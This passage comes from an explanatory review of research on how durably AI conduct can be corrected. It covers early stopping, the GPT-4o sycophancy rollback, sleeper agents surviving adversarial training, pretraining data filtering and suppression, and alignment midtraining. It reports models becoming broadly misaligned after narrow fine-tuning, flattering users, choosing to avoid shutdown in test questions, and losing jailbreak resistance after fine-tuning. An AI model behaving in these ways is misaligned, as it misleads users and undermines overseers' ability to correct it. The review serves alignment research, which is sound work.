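| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

A model can keep changing after its learning curve flattens. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had only 7% of the task left to learn after step 8, but its answers to unrelated questions got much worse over the remaining 32 steps.

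Early stopping has limits as a remedy. A developer has to test for misalignment during the run, and small effects could be missed because a step counts as safe in this study if the difference from the secure-code model isn't statistically significant. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may have left some of the misalignment dormant.

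Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Early stopping might therefore reduce broad misalignment by fitting the training data slightly less well, rather than by finding an equally good fit that avoids it.

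Another approach is to block the internal change during fine-tuning. The persona subspace paper identified a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and removed them from its activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead only reduced it to 26.6%.

### Rolling back or holding back a model

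Developers sometimes have a faster option than retraining. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The following week, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests had looked good, but none of those used to approve the release specifically measured sycophancy.

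OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, then restored the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Retraining might also have worked, but restoring old parameters is quick, and the company already knew how that version behaved with real users. However, a rollback discards any improvements from the update, and it only works if an earlier version doesn't have the fault.

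A developer can also hold a model back before release. Suppose internal tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and the company shelves it. An outsider can't tell from that decision alone whether corrections failed, whether the company needs more time to check them, or whether it hasn't tried any yet.

### Could repeated corrections lose force?

One worry is that each new correction will achieve less than the one before. This is plausible but hypothetical.

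Suppose a model misleads users in two situations, one that comes up in 10% of test conversations and one that comes up in 1 in 10,000. The developer collects 100 failures from about 1,000 conversations and trains on them, and the common failure stops. Collecting another 100 failures then takes about a million conversations. The second correction therefore requires far more testing and makes much less difference to the average user.

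Corrections could also make the remaining failures harder to find, as adversarial training seems to have done in some sleeper agents. Training with rewards will be slow wherever the model almost never produces the wanted response.

But most of the slowdown in this example comes from the difficulty of finding failures. Once the developer has 100 examples of the rare failure, it might be as easy to train away as the common one was. To find out whether the model itself becomes harder to correct, researchers could bring back the same behaviour several times, correct it with the same data each time, and count the training steps each correction takes.

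*Alignment Dynamics* includes one repeated alignment, and the second round was faster than the first. Its experiments with harmful advice suggest that bad behaviour also returns more easily after the first time. After many rounds, correction and relapse might therefore both be quick.

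## Does shaping behaviour earlier in training last better?

If correcting a finished model often has only a shallow effect, developers could instead intervene during pretraining, either by leaving dangerous text out of the data or by adding text that shows how the model should behave. Later learning might then build on these changes, which would make them harder to undo.

Early shaping could also last less well, because later training can overwrite what a model learns early and weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of early updates. Most experiments avoid this problem because their early interventions continue until the end of pretraining, but this means they test the effect of duration as much as timing.

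### Leaving knowledge out

Some of the strongest evidence for early intervention comes from data filtering, which removes text on a chosen subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they left out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

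The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker could do with any model whose parameters are public. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results.

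Filtering whole documents removes some harmless text and misses stray sentences in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a loss on medical text that an ordinary model would reach with about a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to deliberate fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

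The approach also extends beyond text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and that restoring the lost ability takes more resources in larger models.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered text out of the training data and also trained the model against that text. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, again with medicine as the test subject. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, usually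 at five times the current learning rate.

Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps repair much of the damage, as a retain loss would. To test how well the suppression lasted, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed and counted the tokens needed for its loss on other PubMed articles to fall to that of a model pretrained on all the data. They compared suppression with both kinds of filtering and with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

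| Model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the fine-tuning needed for relearning to about 20 times the amount needed after document filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining raised it to only about 1.5 times that amount. Yet before fine-tuning, the unlearned model had done worse on medical questions, with a loss on the answers 4.69 above the ordinary model's, compared with 4.09 for the suppressed model. How much a model seems to have forgotten is therefore a poor predictor of how easily it can relearn.

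Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When both used the same averages instead, the models' loss on medical text was far higher at first, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

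It's less clear that timing explains the advantage over unlearning, because the comparison also changes the method. RMU works differently from gradient ascent, and the suppression steps alternated with ordinary training throughout pretraining. A cleaner test would continue training a finished model with the same mixture of ordinary and suppression steps. If that worked equally well, the mixing would matter more than the timing.

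The protection is also small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, or roughly six pretraining batches. The protection from document filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens, less than one batch.

The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* may not conflict with this result, because the tests are different. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialist biology, whereas loss on PubMed articles can fall partly because the model learns how such articles are written. When Glarou and Jaggi tested their two largest models on medical questions, suppression kept an advantage over document filtering through a much longer attack (about 16 million tokens for the largest model), but by the end it did no better than token filtering.

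### Why knowledge is different from conduct

These experiments measure how much training it takes to teach a model a subject it never properly learned. Correcting conduct is a different problem. If a model has no information about a virus, fine-tuning has to supply the facts. But a model that flatters its users can probably already criticise a business plan, so a small change may be enough to make it do so. A small change may also be enough to make an honest model flatter its users, because it has learned what flattery looks like.

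Filtering training data can't easily remove a model's ability to flatter, because flattery appears in novels, letters, advertisements and ordinary conversation. A model also needs to recognise flattery to avoid it.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical knowledge from models did not make their conduct harder to change. They filtered out medical text and then trained models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models had much less medical knowledge than an unfiltered model, but they generalised better from the refusal training.

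### When should safety data start?

The evidence on timing is mixed for conduct. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful text rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refused harmful requests. One model trained on this data from the start (0%). Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before the researchers added the safety data, and one trained only on safe text throughout.

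In some runs they also put a warning tag in harmful passages. This let them use SafeBeam, which generates text by comparing several continuations at once and dropping those most likely to lead to the tag.

With ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those that started after 20% or 60%. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe before fine-tuning, which is further evidence that removing bad examples doesn't produce good conduct. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best in most tests, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But when the researchers searched for strings of text that would get past the models' refusals, the SafeBeam models that started at 20% or 60% were more resistant.

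To test whether the effects lasted, Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems. The safest model then came from a start after about 20% with ordinary generation, and from a start at 0% with SafeBeam. The best starting point therefore depended on the generation method, although some later papers, including *DETER*, cite this study as evidence that earlier is generally better.

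Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need a general understanding of language so that safety training can build on it, but they haven't tested this explanation. The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, which makes timing hard to separate from quantity. However, if only quantity mattered, starting at 0% would have worked best in every test, and it didn't.

Glarou and Jaggi controlled for this more carefully. They gave every model the same number of suppression steps, spaced more closely when suppression started later, and adjusted the suppression strength so that each model lost about the same amount of general ability. The table shows how much PubMed fine-tuning each model needed, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

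| Model | Suppression from the start | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224M | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521M | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size. In the 521-million-parameter model, though, an early start kept about 85% of that resistance and raised the loss on biology questions by only 0.70, compared with 1.02 for a late start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network needs some training before it represents medicine separately from other subjects, and that larger networks may reach this point sooner.

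Filtering is different because a model can learn from medical text until the filtering starts. Glarou and Jaggi report that Rathi and Radford found filtering less effective when it started later. The best time to intervene therefore depends on whether the aim is to prevent learning or to change what the model has learned.

### Teaching with stories about AI

Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to films about dangerous AI, and a model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faced a difficult choice and took either the aligned action or the misaligned one. They then added one kind or the other to the training text, where it made up about 1% of the total.

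The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Before post-training, the model without extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% with the aligned documents and rose to 51% with the misaligned ones. The aligned documents also cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

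The benefit survived supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred and rejected responses. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. But the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the one without extra documents, which would not be expected if post-training simply preserved what each model had learned about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that including examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

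The benefit came from adding the aligned documents before post-training, and adding them earlier made little difference. Models that saw the documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. The short stage used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

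In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger scale. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems.

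The three versions still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller and mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without extra documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. More reinforcement learning usually had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

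In both studies, then, such documents affected behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents. It is still unclear whether the effect extends to other situations, since Tice and colleagues used only short questions with two answers and no reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model could learn the expected answer to a question about AI without behaving better when carrying out tasks.

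OpenAI's result is also preliminary. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. They added the documents only in midtraining and acknowledge that the effect might survive reinforcement learning better if the documents were added earlier. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but safety training might have strengthened it. They didn't check whether the documents had made the models better at recognising tests, which could raise scores without improving behaviour.

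### A few examples can override midtraining

Midtraining could settle what a model should learn from ambiguous examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares the work out fairly or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules gave the same answer.

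When the rules later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This result is less surprising than it may seem from the percentages, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both rules and so gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. Choosing the cheapest crew fitted all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fitted only 8,028. Only the remaining 164 fine-tuning examples distinguished the rules, and training on them outweighed the midtraining.

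The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following its rules over making a profit, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Midtraining also had less effect when followed by a different kind of training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, it raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without reasoning.

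Most of these experiments used a single random seed and one simple task, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. Even so, the results are evidence that a large amount of earlier training does not always protect behaviour from a small amount of later training.

### The same text, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of how early and late training affect conduct. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and added short comments to about 10% of the documents. In each comment, an assistant judged the preceding text by a written set of values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both then received the same fine-tuning.

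The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model with early comments preferred the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. In smaller models with a fifth as much training, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

Minder and colleagues then trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became worse at following the values and handling the dilemmas, but those with early comments still did better than the others. Every model also became much less resistant to jailbreaks. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented both problems.

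Staying ahead doesn't show that early values fade more slowly. If one model's score falls from 90 to 70 and another's from 70 to 50, the first is still better, but both have lost 20 points. The early comments clearly had a stronger initial effect, which is useful in itself. To show that the effect also lasts better, researchers would need to start with models that behave equally well and compare how quickly they get worse.

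The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning the model with responses in the same style as the comments, and much of it disappeared with ordinary responses. The researchers did not test whether the advantage persists after reinforcement learning, which had weakened the effects of midtraining in the other studies.

These results seem to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents work almost as well as early ones. This may be because Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of many test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were further from the training text. A short late stage may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, while values that apply in other situations may take longer to learn.

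Other work also suggests that the order of training matters, though starting earliest is not always best. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour from pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour from post-training, and recommends mixing specialised text into pretraining so that it never dominates a batch. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finds that the last stretch of pretraining text can measurably affect how much ordinary post-training weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

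### What early intervention costs

Early intervention adds little compute if a developer already plans to pretrain a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier that checked flagged documents used less than 1% of the training compute. Suppression added about 2% to the compute in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, though it needed roughly a third to a half more memory. Some interventions slightly reduce general ability. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the average score on standard tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

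If the developer discovers the problem after pretraining, changing the early data means pretraining the model again, which takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. In Chen and colleagues' automated search for corrections, each attempt took about half an hour on a single GPU, for a model of similar size or smaller. With the compute needed for one new pretraining run, a developer could try tens of thousands of such corrections.

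Midtraining is a compromise that is short enough for a developer to try several versions from the same checkpoint and discard those that don't work. Tice and colleagues' extra stage used 1 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the base model, so it would take under 40 GPU-hours if each token needed the same compute. OpenAI's researchers chose midtraining partly because its risks are easier to check in advance, which makes developers more likely to adopt it.

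Lasting effects can also be a disadvantage. If values from early pretraining are harder to change, any mistakes in them will be too, and the developer may not discover those mistakes until the model is finished. The case for accepting that risk is strongest when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model with public parameters, because the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.
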